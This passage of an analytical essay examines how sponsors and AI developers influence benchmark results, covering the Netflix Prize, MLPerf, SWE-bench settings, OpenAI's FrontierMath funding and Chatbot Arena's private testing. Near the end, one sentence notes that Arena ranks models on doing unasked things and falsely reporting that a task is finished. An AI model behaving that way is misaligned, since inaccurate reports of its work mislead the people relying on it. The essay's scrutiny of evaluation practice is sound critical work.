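In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), M. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, agrees that understanding matters more than results, but finds it obvious that corporations have other goals. He argues that universities and journals spent decades rewarding mathematicians for output, so it is strange to blame machines for producing a lot of it. He would have liked the medallists to demand changes to those rewards. This seems right but incomplete, because bad incentives at universities do not excuse a company for making them worse.

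Timothy Nguyen, who works at Google DeepMind, answers that mathematicians' idea of understanding has always changed. They routinely use theorems whose proofs they have not fully understood, and he thinks they can build on machine-checked proofs in the same way. If a famous problem turns out to be easy for a computer, he regards that as a discovery in itself.

Timothy Gowers, also a Fields medallist, is closer to the signatories in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026). He says that OpenAI has given him free and early access to its models but has not paid him. He agrees that people learn from working on a problem even when they fail, as he did when he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about 11. But some mathematicians mainly want to solve problems and see understanding as a means to that end, and he doesn't want to call their temperament wrong.

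Gowers also gives a rare account of a company's success changing an academic's research. His group at Cambridge was trying to make computers prove theorems by studying how people do it. He says one of the main motivations for that work has disappeared now that language models can prove theorems without such insights, though he still thinks the question is worth studying. Nobody bought his group or set it a different task, so an analysis of grants would not show this effect.

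OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems on 6 October and withdrew three for errors in less than 24 hours, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM), founded the month before, replied that mathematicians had not asked for this work. AHM (2026) also says that an advisory group on mathematics and AI, which OpenAI had cited in its own support, had advised companies not to test advanced problems on their internal models.

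Three withdrawals out of 722 is a low rate, but one day is very little time to find mistakes. The Caltech letter had already objected that mathematicians have to check, explain and sometimes refute such results without pay or credit. If one manuscript takes an expert a week, 722 would take one person nearly 14 years. Proof-checking software can find errors in a proof that is in a suitable form, but somebody still has to identify the new idea and trace the earlier work it uses. Mathematicians who do this spend time on problems from OpenAI's list that they could have spent on their own.

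## How the scoring rule is set

After a sponsor chooses a task, someone has to decide how to score the entries. Organisers often choose a metric because it is easy to compute and explain. In the apple contest, accuracy was easier to compute and explain than penalty points, but penalty points would have served the importer better. A scientist might prefer a different score, one that helps explain why a method works.

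### The Netflix Prize

In 2006 Netflix rented out DVDs by post. Its program Cinematch predicted how many stars, from one to five, a customer would give a film. Netflix (2006) offered $1 million for predictions at least 10 per cent more accurate than Cinematch's. It published more than 100 million dated ratings that some 480,000 customers had given to nearly 18,000 films. Teams had to predict the stars for another 2.8 million ratings, for which Netflix gave only the customer, the film and the date.

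The metric was the root-mean-square error:

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - r_i)^2}$$

Here *p* is the predicted number of stars, *r* the number the customer actually gave, and *n* the number of ratings. Because the errors are squared, a prediction two stars off counts four times as much as a prediction one star off, so a team does best to avoid bold predictions it is unsure of.

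Predicting each film's average rating for every customer gives an error of 1.0540, according to *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge* (2012). Cinematch scored 0.9514 on the half of the hidden ratings that Netflix used for its public leaderboard, and 0.9525 on the half that would decide the prize. It was therefore a little under 10 per cent better than the plain averages, and Netflix was asking for about as much again:

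$$0.90 \times 0.9525 \approx 0.8572$$

Netflix used one half of the hidden ratings for the leaderboard and the other half to decide the prize, and it did not tell the teams which ratings were in which half. A team could adjust its predictions to climb the leaderboard, but those adjustments might not help on the half that decided the prize.

The teams gained more than 8.5 per cent in the first 18 months, as a contestant recalls in Caltech's *Recommend a Movie, Win a Million Bucks*, but the last point and a half took more than another year. One likely reason is that people rate films inconsistently, in ways no program can predict. Amatriain, writing from inside Netflix in *Big & Personal* (2013), puts the prize target fairly close to the limit that this inconsistency sets.

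In June 2009 an alliance of former rivals called BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos passed a 10 per cent improvement on the leaderboard, which gave all teams 30 days to submit final entries. Other teams merged to form The Ensemble. BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos submitted its last entry 24 minutes before the deadline, and The Ensemble submitted one with four minutes left, according to Gizmodo's *Netflix Prize Competition Comes to a Thrilling Conclusion*. The Ensemble finished ahead on the leaderboard, by 10.10 per cent to 10.09. On the ratings used to decide the winner, both teams scored 0.8567, an improvement of 10.06 per cent. Under the rules, scores were rounded to four decimal places and the earlier of two tied entries won. BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos had submitted 20 minutes earlier, so it received the million dollars.

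### What Netflix used

The best entry of the contest's first year combined 107 algorithms, took its makers more than 2,000 hours and improved on Cinematch by 8.43 per cent. Netflix's engineers picked out the two algorithms that performed best individually. One, matrix factorisation, describes each film and each customer with a short list of numbers learned from the ratings, and predicts a high rating where the two lists match. It had an error of 0.8914. The other, a type of neural network called a restricted Boltzmann machine, had an error of 0.8990. Blending the two lowered the error to 0.88, about 7.5 per cent better than Cinematch, so the other 105 algorithms together added less than one percentage point of improvement.

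The engineers then had to make the two algorithms work with more than 5 billion ratings instead of 100 million, and with new ratings arriving all the time. Netflix put both into use. *The Netflix Recommender System* (Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, 2015) reported that the company still used algorithms from the contest to predict ratings.

The entry that won the Netflix Prize in 2009 blended hundreds of models. Netflix tested some of the entry's new methods, but Amatriain says the extra accuracy did not seem to justify the engineering work. Netflix had also begun streaming films, which let it see what people watched, on what device and for how long. When it only mailed DVDs, a star rating was the main sign that a customer had watched a film at all.

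Netflix still got good value from the contest. The two algorithms it adopted came from an entry that won a $50,000 interim prize, although the million-dollar prize had presumably attracted many of the teams. The later part of the contest mostly gave Netflix publicity.

### Lower error and worse advice

Netflix wanted to recommend films that people would enjoy. Amatriain calls RMSE a "proxy question", chosen because it was easier to evaluate. Suppose a customer would give film A five stars and film B four, and two programs make these predictions:

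| Program | Film A (truly 5) | Film B (truly 4) | RMSE | Recommends first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.4 | 4.5 | 0.55 | B |
| Second | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.00 | A |

The first program's error is the square root of (0.6² + 0.5²) ÷ 2, or about 0.55. It would easily beat the second program in Netflix's contest, but it would recommend the wrong film. The second program's predictions are a full star too low for both films, which does no harm if the customer sees only the recommendation, because the films are still ranked in the right order.

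The formula also gives every rating the same weight. A team could lower its error by learning to distinguish films a customer would rate one star from those they would rate two, though no sensible service would recommend either to that customer.

*Performance of Recommender Algorithms on Top-n Recommendation Tasks* (2010), which Yehuda Koren of the winning team co-wrote, compared several leading methods by whether they put suitable films on a short list. It found that a lower RMSE often did not produce a better list. A crude method that ignored individual tastes did almost as well as the sophisticated ones, though a few very popular films can distort such comparisons.

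The Netflix contest scored entries on prediction error and did not measure customer satisfaction. Popular Science's *Netflix Awards $1 Million Prize For Improved Recommendations Engine* (2009) reported that Netflix, when it awarded the prize, said the 10.06 per cent improvement meant twice as much customer satisfaction. Nothing in the error score supports that claim, since the error fell by less than a tenth of a star.

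RMSE suited Netflix reasonably well in 2006, because the company showed customers predicted star ratings, but by 2009 its main advantage was convenience. It also suited academics, since anyone with the data could compute it, and many kept trying to lower it even though they knew the limits of such scores.

### Why the sequel never ran

A second contest would have come closer to what Netflix needed. In September 2009, the company announced that teams would predict the tastes of customers who seldom or never rated films. For this, it planned to release customers' ages, genders, postal codes and past choices.

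Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), at the University of Texas, had already shown in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* that the first dataset was not anonymous. Netflix had replaced names with numbers and said it had altered some of the ratings. They calculated that an outsider who knew eight of a customer's ratings and their dates could pick out that customer's record in 99 per cent of cases, even if two of the ratings were wrong and the dates were up to two weeks out. Someone might learn that much by talking about films with a colleague.

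Narayanan and Shmatikov also compared the Netflix data with public reviews by a few dozen users of the Internet Movie Database and found very strong matches for two of them. As they acknowledge, two matches don't show how many customers could be identified this way, but a person's full list of films can suggest political or sexual preferences that they never made public. The researchers released a first draft of their paper two weeks after the data came out, according to their 2010 open letter to Netflix, so the company had nearly three years' warning before it announced the sequel.

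The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) raised concerns in late 2009, and customers sued Netflix under a law that bars video rental firms from disclosing what people rent. Netflix settled the lawsuit and cancelled the contest in March 2010. Mithal (2010) closed the FTC's inquiry without deciding whether Netflix had broken the law. Netflix had promised to give any future dataset only to researchers who accepted limits on its use.

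Gomez-Uribe and Hunt describe how Netflix now compares recommenders by testing them on different groups of members and measuring how much the members watch and whether they keep subscribing. These measures are much closer to the company's interests than RMSE was, but outsiders cannot compete on them. They may also differ from the members' interests, since people can watch more television than they would like.

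### MLPerf, where competitors write the rules

MLPerf measures how fast computers train and run AI models. Companies that sell AI chips wrote its rules together with some of their customers and several universities, whereas Netflix wrote its competition's rules alone, for outsiders to follow. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (Mattson, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) set out the original rules for training. About two-thirds of the paper's 37 authors worked for companies, including the chip designers Google, Intel, NVIDIA and Cerebras. MLCommons, the consortium that now runs MLPerf, also publishes a safety benchmark for chatbots.

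MLPerf measures the time a computer takes to train a model to a set quality. In the first round's image test, the target was 74.9 per cent accuracy on ImageNet. MLPerf doesn't use the simplest metric, the number of pictures processed per second, because engineers can raise that number in ways that damage the model, for example by rounding its calculations more coarsely. The damage may appear only late in training.

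Ranking computers by total training time instead of processing speed can change the order. Large computers process pictures in bigger batches, and a model trained that way needs more passes through the data. Mattson and colleagues describe a model that needed about 64 passes with batches of 4,000 pictures and more than 80 with batches of 16,000. Suppose one computer takes 60 seconds per pass and needs 64 passes, while another takes 50 seconds but needs 83. The second processes pictures 20 per cent faster, but it takes 69 minutes to finish training, while the first takes 64.

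Entrants can compete in two divisions. In the closed division, everyone trains a mathematically equivalent model and may adjust only certain settings, so differences in training time come mostly from the hardware and its software. In the open division, entrants may change the model and the training method but must use the same data and measure of quality. Training time varies by chance, so entrants repeat each test five or ten times, drop the fastest and slowest runs, and average the rest.

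MLPerf requires entrants to hand over their code and logs, and peers check these against the rules before it publishes any results. During the review, a company may copy a rival's settings and resubmit its own result, provided it changes nothing else. This helps companies that lack the resources for a long search for the best settings, and it makes the ranking depend more on the machines.

There is a good case for letting competitors write such rules. They know which tricks engineers use, and each has a strong reason to stop the others from using them. If Alder and Birch had written the apple contest's rules together, Birch would have objected to Alder's rule about blue trays, which an outside referee might have missed. Companies are also more likely to accept a defeat under rules they helped to write.

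The best 16-chip entries became 1.3 times faster on average between the first two rounds, which were six months apart, although the hardware had not changed and some quality targets had risen. Mattson and colleagues attribute part of the gain to changes in the rules and to better benchmark code. They believe that much of the rest came from improvements to software that ordinary customers use, but they are assessing the benefits of their own consortium's work and may not be impartial.

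Rivalry gives much less protection where all the competitors want the same thing. If Alder and Birch both rejected too many sound apples, neither would propose a penalty for it. MLPerf's early rules left several such matters to the entrants. Results in the first two rounds listed the number of chips but did not have to include cost or power, so a buyer could not easily tell how much it would cost to match a fast result. Entrants could also skip tests, and MLPerf gave no overall score. Mattson and colleagues argue reasonably that no single weighting of the tests would suit every user, and that some chips serve only certain purposes. But allowing entrants to skip tests also lets a company enter only those it expects to do well in.

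MLPerf's timing rules exclude up to 20 minutes that a computer spends preparing the model. The stated reason is that real training jobs last much longer than these tests, so the preparation would matter less. But the largest machines finished some tests in minutes, so their preparation could take longer than the work that was timed. The exclusion may well be fair, but it also suits the companies with the largest machines, and a buyer with many short jobs would want those minutes included.

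The computing power needed to run a benchmark can keep smaller companies out of the contest. *AIBench Training* (2020), which presents a competing benchmark, estimated that one run of all seven MLPerf tests took more than 355 hours, and that five runs would take over 74 days. A bigger computer would need much less time, but smaller companies don't have one.

Customers have some influence. *MLPerf Inference Benchmark* (2019) reports that the organisers took advice from users and practitioners when setting the limits on response time and quality for MLPerf's tests of running trained models. Letting such users vote on the rules, as well as comment on them, would better protect against interests that the sellers share.

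### When each company sets its own conditions

AI companies have no comparable agreement about how to test their language models, so two companies can report scores on the same benchmark after running it quite differently. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* (2026) compares the settings that companies used for SWE-bench Verified, a programming test. Its author also wrote OpenAI's post on the test's flaws.

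Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of the 500 tasks and gave it a command line, a file editor and a planning tool. For Claude 4 it used all 500 tasks, removed the planning tool and turned off reasoning, in which a model works through a problem before answering. For Claude Opus 4.6 it turned reasoning on and averaged the scores from 25 trials. For Opus 4.7 it set reasoning to its maximum and averaged five trials. OpenAI used 477 tasks from o3-mini onward and, where it gave details, averaged four trials. Google averaged ten trials for Gemini 3.

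The choice of tasks alone can change a model's score by more than the gap between leading models. Suppose a model solves 400 of the 500 tasks, or 80 per cent. If a company leaves out 23 tasks that the model would have failed, the score rises to 400 out of 477, or 83.9 per cent. If the missing tasks are as easy as the others, the score barely changes. A company may have a good reason for omitting tasks, such as software that will not run on its computers, but readers cannot correct for the omission unless they know how the model would have done on those tasks.

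The number of attempts needs more care, because it can affect a score in very different ways. Suppose a model has a 60 per cent chance of answering each question correctly, and a company lets it try five times:

| How the company turns five attempts into a score | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Average the five attempts | 60% |
| Count a question if at least three attempts are right | 68% |
| Count a question if any attempt is right | 99% |

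Averaging 25 attempts instead of five makes a score steadier but not higher, so Anthropic's change in the number of trials is fairly harmless by itself. Voting, which takes the most common of several answers, can raise a score. On the mathematics test AIME, OpenAI used voting across 64 answers for its o1 model and eight for o3. By GPT-5 it had apparently stopped voting and had given the model tools instead. OpenAI warned in a footnote that readers should not directly compare results with and without tools.

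None of this proves that companies choose settings to flatter their models. For Claude 4, Anthropic removed a planning tool and turned off reasoning, which was unlikely to raise the score. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* describes the weeks before a launch as chaotic, and gives the hypothetical example of a company that plans ten trials, finds that three have failed for technical reasons and reports five. This is harmless if nobody looked at the scores first, but otherwise the company can choose the five it likes best, and readers can't tell from the published average that it did.

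Testing models with different tools can also be legitimate, because developers train some models to work with particular software, and customers who will use that software want to know how well the combination performs. The post suggests that an outside tester could report two scores, one under standard conditions and one with the company's own tools. MLPerf already makes a similar distinction, with a closed division for controlled comparisons and an open division where companies can show what they can do with more freedom.

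The post proposes that, until outside testers take over, AI companies agree on shared methods for public benchmarks and jointly publish results for their current and older models. They would then write the rules for their own ranking, as the chip companies do, and would need a similar review by rivals. A developer could publish the instructions and tools it gave the model, and every answer, without releasing the model. Rivals could then repeat the test on any model they can buy access to, but before a launch they would need the developer to give them access.

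## When the company being tested pays for the test or gets early access

A developer can influence claims about its own progress without choosing the task or the metric. It may have paid for the test, seen the answers or privately tried many versions of its model, and readers of its announcement may not know. The two best-documented cases are FrontierMath, a mathematics test that OpenAI paid for, and Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that let developers test models anonymously before release.

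### The FrontierMath contract

Epoch AI, a non-profit research group that tracks progress in AI, announced FrontierMath in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians had written new problems for it, most of which would take a specialist several hours. The best models solved about 2 per cent. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), an account by one of those mathematicians, describes a feeling at the launch that the test would be safe for years.

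Problems like these are expensive. An outsider working from Epoch's job advertisements estimated that the benchmark cost between $400,000 and $2 million. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* says the group approached several possible funders before it settled on OpenAI. The investor Nat Friedman had paid for a pilot.

OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owned them and could see the questions and solutions. Epoch could test any company's models on them and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. It also needed permission to say publicly that OpenAI was involved.

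The contract allowed Epoch to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, but Epoch told only those who asked. The mathematicians had signed agreements to keep their problems secret, and most believed that only Epoch would use the problems, according to a complaint described in The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced a new model, o3, with a FrontierMath score of 25.2 per cent. The same day, Epoch added a sentence to its paper thanking OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark". It did not mention that OpenAI owned the problems or had the solutions. Epoch disclosed this only in January 2025, after one of its contractors complained online. The AI critic Gary Marcus called OpenAI's presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful" (Meyer, 2025, *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’*) and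 demanded to know whether the company had trained on the problems directly or indirectly.

### What OpenAI could have done with the answers

Epoch had only a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train models on FrontierMath. An OpenAI researcher, Nat McAleese, said the company had not used the data to guide the development of o3 at all. No public evidence contradicts this, but outsiders cannot check it. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed OpenAI had reported its score accurately, but said Epoch could not vouch for the score until it had tested o3 on problems whose solutions OpenAI had never seen.

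A company can also benefit from a test without training on it. Suppose it trains 20 small models by different methods and keeps the method whose model solves the most FrontierMath problems. It has then fitted its method to the test, even though none of the models trained on the problems. A rival without access to the problems could do this only if Epoch agreed to test all 20 of its models.

Epoch's safeguard was a held-out set of 50 problems, which Tamay Besiroglu, then its associate director, described as unseen by OpenAI. But in a fuller account, Epoch said that OpenAI would get the questions without the solutions, and that the set was still unfinished in January 2025. So when OpenAI announced its score, Epoch had no finished held-out set it could use to detect a leak.

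Fifty problems would also catch only a large leak. Suppose a model can honestly solve 25 per cent of problems like these. Luck alone would typically create a gap of this size between its scores on the 50 held-out problems and on the other 250:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25 \times 0.75}{50} + \frac{0.25 \times 0.75}{250}} \approx 0.067$$

That is almost 7 percentage points. If leaked solutions had raised a model's score from 25 to 50 per cent, the held-out set would almost certainly have revealed it, but a rise from 25 to 30 per cent would have been too small to distinguish from random variation.

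### From 25 per cent to 10

OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025. Two days later, Epoch published its own result, in which the released model solved only about 10 per cent of the problems. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3* cited the discrepancy as a reason to examine AI benchmarks more closely.

OpenAI had partly disclosed the special conditions. According to Candid.Technology, Mark Chen, its chief research officer, had said that o3 passed 25 per cent "in aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that OpenAI had let the model use an unusually large amount of computing on each problem. The December announcement also included a second o3 score of 10 per cent or less, but the higher figure made the news.

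Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power, better supporting software or different problems. The November 2024 version of FrontierMath had 180 problems, while Epoch tested the released model on 290. If the later set contained the earlier one, the change of problems cannot explain the whole gap. A quarter of 180 is 45, so if o3 had solved those 45 again and failed every newer problem, it would still have scored 15.5 per cent. Computing power, software or changes to the model must then account for the rest. The organisers of the ARC Prize also found that the public o3 differed from the version they had tested before release.

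None of this implies cheating, and companies choose their own test settings for many benchmarks. But outsiders can usually rerun a public benchmark under the company's settings and see how those settings affect the score. Only OpenAI and Epoch had the FrontierMath problems, and OpenAI had not released the version of o3 that scored 25 per cent. Its access to the problems therefore let it announce a record that nobody else could try to reproduce.

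For most of the following year, customers could not buy a model that matched this record. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that no model had reached 25 per cent in Epoch's own tests by September 2025, though GPT-5 came very close with 24.83. Although the December score was a good early sign of what models would soon do, it poorly described the o3 that customers got.

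### Epoch's apology and the end of the test

Epoch defended the sponsorship, saying that building such a test takes substantial resources and that working with industry gives a benchmark more influence. But it apologised for the secrecy, and Besiroglu said Epoch should have pushed harder for the right to be open, particularly with the mathematicians.

Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, acknowledged in *What is Epoch?* (2025) that OpenAI's exclusive access had reduced confidence in its models' FrontierMath scores. This made the benchmark less useful to OpenAI for advertising those models. Sevilla promised that Epoch would own its future benchmarks, offer AI companies access on equal terms, tell all contributors who was paying and name the funders on release. FrontierMath's web pages now state that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it.

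Epoch has also shown how to test a company's system without giving the company the problems. It had added a harder set called Tier 4, with 50 problems meant as short research projects, and in 2026 it tested a Google system on 48 of them. Epoch's staff entered the problems and collected the answers themselves, and the developers could not watch the system work. *AI co-mathematician* (2026), the paper on that system, reports that it solved 23 of the 48, a record at the time. The comparison with earlier models is imperfect because Epoch normally limits how much text a model may produce on each problem. But this score is still stronger evidence than o3's that AI had improved at mathematics, because Google had never had the answers.

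In May 2026, Epoch reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in the questions or official answers of about a third of the problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the corrected version of 12 June fixed 135 problems and dropped 12, together 42 per cent of the original 350. Earlier scores therefore reflect errors in the benchmark as well as mistakes by the models.

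Those mistakes could be used to test OpenAI's word. A model that had memorised the official solutions would sometimes repeat their wrong answers, while a model that worked the problems out would seldom arrive at the same wrong numbers. If o3's answers from December 2024 still exist, Epoch and OpenAI could compare them with the faulty ones, and the result would be more convincing than a verbal agreement.

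In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved the last Tier 4 problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared Tier 4 saturated, as 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) reported. "Saturated" here means that at least one AI system has solved each problem, which is a weaker result than one model solving them all in a single run. OpenAI's ownership makes its scores a little harder to interpret, but Google's blind result makes it very unlikely that leaked answers explain the progress.

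Epoch's newer tests mostly avoid the question of who holds the answers. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. A system has to prove or disprove each one on a fixed budget, in a form that a computer can check. A sponsor cannot see the solutions early because nobody has found them, but if it saw the list early, it could start work on the problems before its rivals.

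### How Chatbot Arena ranks models

Chatbot Arena, later LMArena and now Arena, shows each visitor answers from two unnamed models, and the visitor votes for the better one or for a tie. Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that statisticians also use for sports. It gives each model *i* a strength π, such that:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j}$$

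A model three times as strong as its opponent should win 75 per cent of the time. On Arena's scale, a 400-point lead means a model is ten times as strong as its opponent. A 100-point lead therefore corresponds to winning 64 per cent of votes, and a 10-point lead to only about 51 per cent.

The formula can rank two models that have never been compared directly. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A should usually beat C. This works only if visitors keep asking similar things, if a chain of shared opponents connects all the models, and if the votes behind each published score are a fair sample.

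While Arena was still a Berkeley research project, its donors included Google's subsidiary Kaggle, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Together AI, which sells access to AI models. Arena raised $100 million as a company in May 2025. The University of California's investment arm helped lead the next round, in January 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026). Cooley's *LMArena Secures $150 Million Series A* (2026), a notice from Arena's lawyers, also lists Andreessen Horowitz, Kleiner Perkins and Lightspeed among the investors. Lightspeed and Khosla Ventures led the October 2026 round.

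Some of Arena's owners also own part of the companies that Arena ranks. Khosla was an early investor in OpenAI, and Lightspeed led a funding round for Anthropic in 2025. Since they have stakes in rival companies, they probably don't all want the same winner, but they share an interest in the public thinking well of the leading models.

### Llama 4

In April 2025 Meta released its Llama 4 models, and one of them took second place on the LMArena leaderboard, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta had entered a version labelled "experimental", which wrote long, lively answers full of emojis. Many people assumed this was the version they could download, but users of the public model soon noticed that it gave much plainer answers, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*.

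The organisers said in a statement that Willison (2025) reprinted that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to please human voters. They published more than 2,000 of the model's contests, changed their rules and added the public version to the leaderboard, where it ranked around 32nd.

The visitors who voted for the experimental model did prefer its answers, but its rank misled readers who used it to judge a different model.

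### The Leaderboard Illusion

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, an audit of Arena that covered 243 models from 42 developers and about two million votes. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on the leaderboard, as the paper discloses. Others were at universities including Stanford, Princeton and MIT.

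The audit's best-known finding is that Meta tested 27 private versions of its models on the main leaderboard in the months before it released Llama 4. Google tested ten between January and March, and the researchers found none from academic laboratories. A developer could see the private results, release whichever version it liked and withhold the other scores. The audit does not establish that Meta chose its public entry because it scored highest of the 27.

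Developers also received very different amounts of data. The researchers estimated that OpenAI's models had received 20.4 per cent of all the data and Google's 19.2 per cent. On some days, a single model from either company appeared in as many as 34 per cent of contests, while the highest figure for the small company Reka was 3.3 per cent. A developer that runs its model on its own computers sees every request visitors send to the model, so more contests give the developer more examples of what Arena's voters ask.

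These examples are useful because visitors repeat themselves. Among the requests that Arena sent to Cohere's models in December 2024, 7.3 per cent came up again word for word in January. To estimate the benefit, the researchers trained three copies of a small model, changing only the share of training examples that came from Arena:

| Share of training examples from Arena | Wins against a small Llama model on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
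|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

ArenaHard consists of 500 difficult requests from Arena, and another AI model judges the answers. Scores on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, did not improve. The training seems to have made the model better at the kind of request Arena receives without making it more knowledgeable.

Finally, Arena had largely stopped showing voters 205 of the 243 models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. This affected 80 per cent of proprietary models and a modestly higher 88 to 89 per cent of open ones. The stronger reason for concern came from the researchers' simulations, in which removing one model partway through, while visitors' requests were changing, reversed the order of others. A model removed early keeps a score based on older requests, and its former opponents' scores still depend on that score.

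### The best of 27

Suppose a developer enters 27 identical copies of a model. Their true strengths are the same, but each copy meets different voters and so gets a slightly different score. If the noise in the scores follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ points, the highest score will on average be about 2σ above the truth:

$$E[\max(s_1, \ldots, s_{27})] \approx s + 2.0\,\sigma$$

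Publishing only the top result raises the reported score about two standard deviations above the model's true score without any improvement in the model.

How much that matters depends on the number of votes. For a model facing opponents of about its own strength, with no ties, σ is roughly 347 divided by the square root of the number of votes:

| Votes for each copy | Noise (σ) | Average gain from publishing the best of 27 |
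|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11 points | 22 points |
| 3,000 | 6 points | 13 points |
| 10,000 | 3.5 points | 7 points |

A gain of 22 points would raise a model's expected share of wins only from 50 to 53 per cent, which few users would notice, but it can still move the model up several places on a crowded leaderboard. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them.

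Selecting the best version is partly legitimate because real versions differ in quality. If the true scores of the 27 have a standard deviation of 15 points and the noise has one of 11, the published winner will appear about 37 points better than the average version. About 24 of those points reflect voters' real preference for that version, and the other 13 are luck. New votes will gradually remove only the part due to luck.

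### Arena's reply

Arena rejected most of the audit. It pointed out that the simulated gain from private testing depended on a spread of scores that the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. This criticism is fair, and the audit also describes the simulation inconsistently. A summary gives a gain of about 100 points from ten versions, while the main text gives about 50 points from 20. Arena calculated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes each, and said the gain would shrink to zero as new votes arrived.

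That estimate is close to what the simple formula predicts, so selection by luck alone is a much smaller problem than the paper's largest figure suggests. But new votes remove the inflation only gradually. If a model starts with 1,000 votes and 22 undeserved points, and Arena keeps those votes in the calculation, it will still be about 7 points too high after another 2,000 votes. The inflation is greatest at launch, when the developer announces the model's rank and journalists report it.

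Arena also said that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so their scores did not really differ. This is true, but it also supports the researchers' point, because if scores can vary that much by chance, a developer with many entries has more chances to get a high score by luck.

Arena objected that open models made up 40.9 per cent of its contests, not 8.8 per cent. The figures differ mostly because the two sides defined "open" differently. The audit gives 8.9 per cent for fully open-source models and another 29.7 per cent for models whose developers release only the trained parameters, for a total of 38.6 per cent. Arena was also right that the training experiment used ArenaHard instead of real voters. ArenaHard's rankings had matched Arena's very closely among ordinary models, but nobody had shown that they would still match for models trained on Arena's own requests.

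The sharpest disagreement was over fairness. Arena said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could test several versions if there was room. It had tested nine versions for Cohere in 2025. But it promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that all developers could test multiple versions, which suggests that the existing policy had not made this clear and that small laboratories may not have known they could.

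In a separate statement quoted by The Decoder, Arena's organisers said that helping developers find the version people prefer was positive. That is a good reason to offer developers private testing, but a weaker reason to keep the other scores private, because Arena could offer the same service and publish all the scores.

### What Arena changed

The rules of April 2026, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, meet some of the audit's recommendations:

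| What the audit recommended | Arena's rule in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those from private tests | Only the developer sees private results, and it may withdraw a model |
| Set a public limit on private versions, such as three at a time | Several allowed, with no stated number |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models | No such requirement |
| Show voters the models whose scores are least certain | Usually equal chances, with more for new and leading models |
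| List all retired models | Adopted |

When a score comes from votes cast before a model's release, Arena now marks it as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. A developer that wants a public score before release must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model, and then do so within two weeks. If the two versions differ, Arena removes the score. Under this rule, Arena would have removed Llama 4's score, because Meta released a different version from the one tested on Arena.

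However, Arena still lets developers test several versions of a model privately and choose which to publish, and it still gives them the conversations from those tests. Readers can't tell from a new top-ranked model's score whether its developer tried one version or 27.

### How the testers earn their money

Arena's paid service began in September 2025, months after the audit. Pulse 2.0's *LMArena* names OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies that use its evaluations. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, says Arena's growth depends on how actively AI laboratories test and release models. A strict limit on private versions might therefore cost Arena money. The fees cannot explain why private testing began, because Arena's rules on it are older than the paid service, but they may make the practice harder to end.

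LMArena promised in its 2025 funding announcement that it would always be neutral. Since October 2026 it has ranked models on whether they do things nobody asked for, attribute statements to the wrong source or falsely report finishing a task. OpenAI's models took several of the top places in the first results, according to IT之家, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came sixth. There is no sign that payment affected this order. But LMArena now publicly ranks its customers' products on their behavior, and a customer that dislikes its rank can spend less with the company.

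Artificial Analysis, which ranks models by ability, speed and price, sells research subscriptions to businesses and private testing to AI companies. It says nobody can pay for a place in its public rankings. Subscribers who are choosing a model want accurate scores, so their money gives the firm a reason to be strict with developers. The fees for private testing give it a reason to be lenient, and the firm does not appear to publish how much of its income comes from each source.

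Epoch combines philanthropic grants with paid work for AI companies, governments and others. It charges clients at least as much as industry consultants do, to avoid subsidising them, and spends the profits on public research. In 2025 it was considering whether to test companies' models before release, but worried that confidentiality agreements would stop it from publishing what it learned. All three testers take money from AI developers. Epoch is probably the most able to do without any one client or grant because it has a mix of both, but it did not have that freedom with FrontierMath after it signed OpenAI's contract.

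### Payment, access and secrecy

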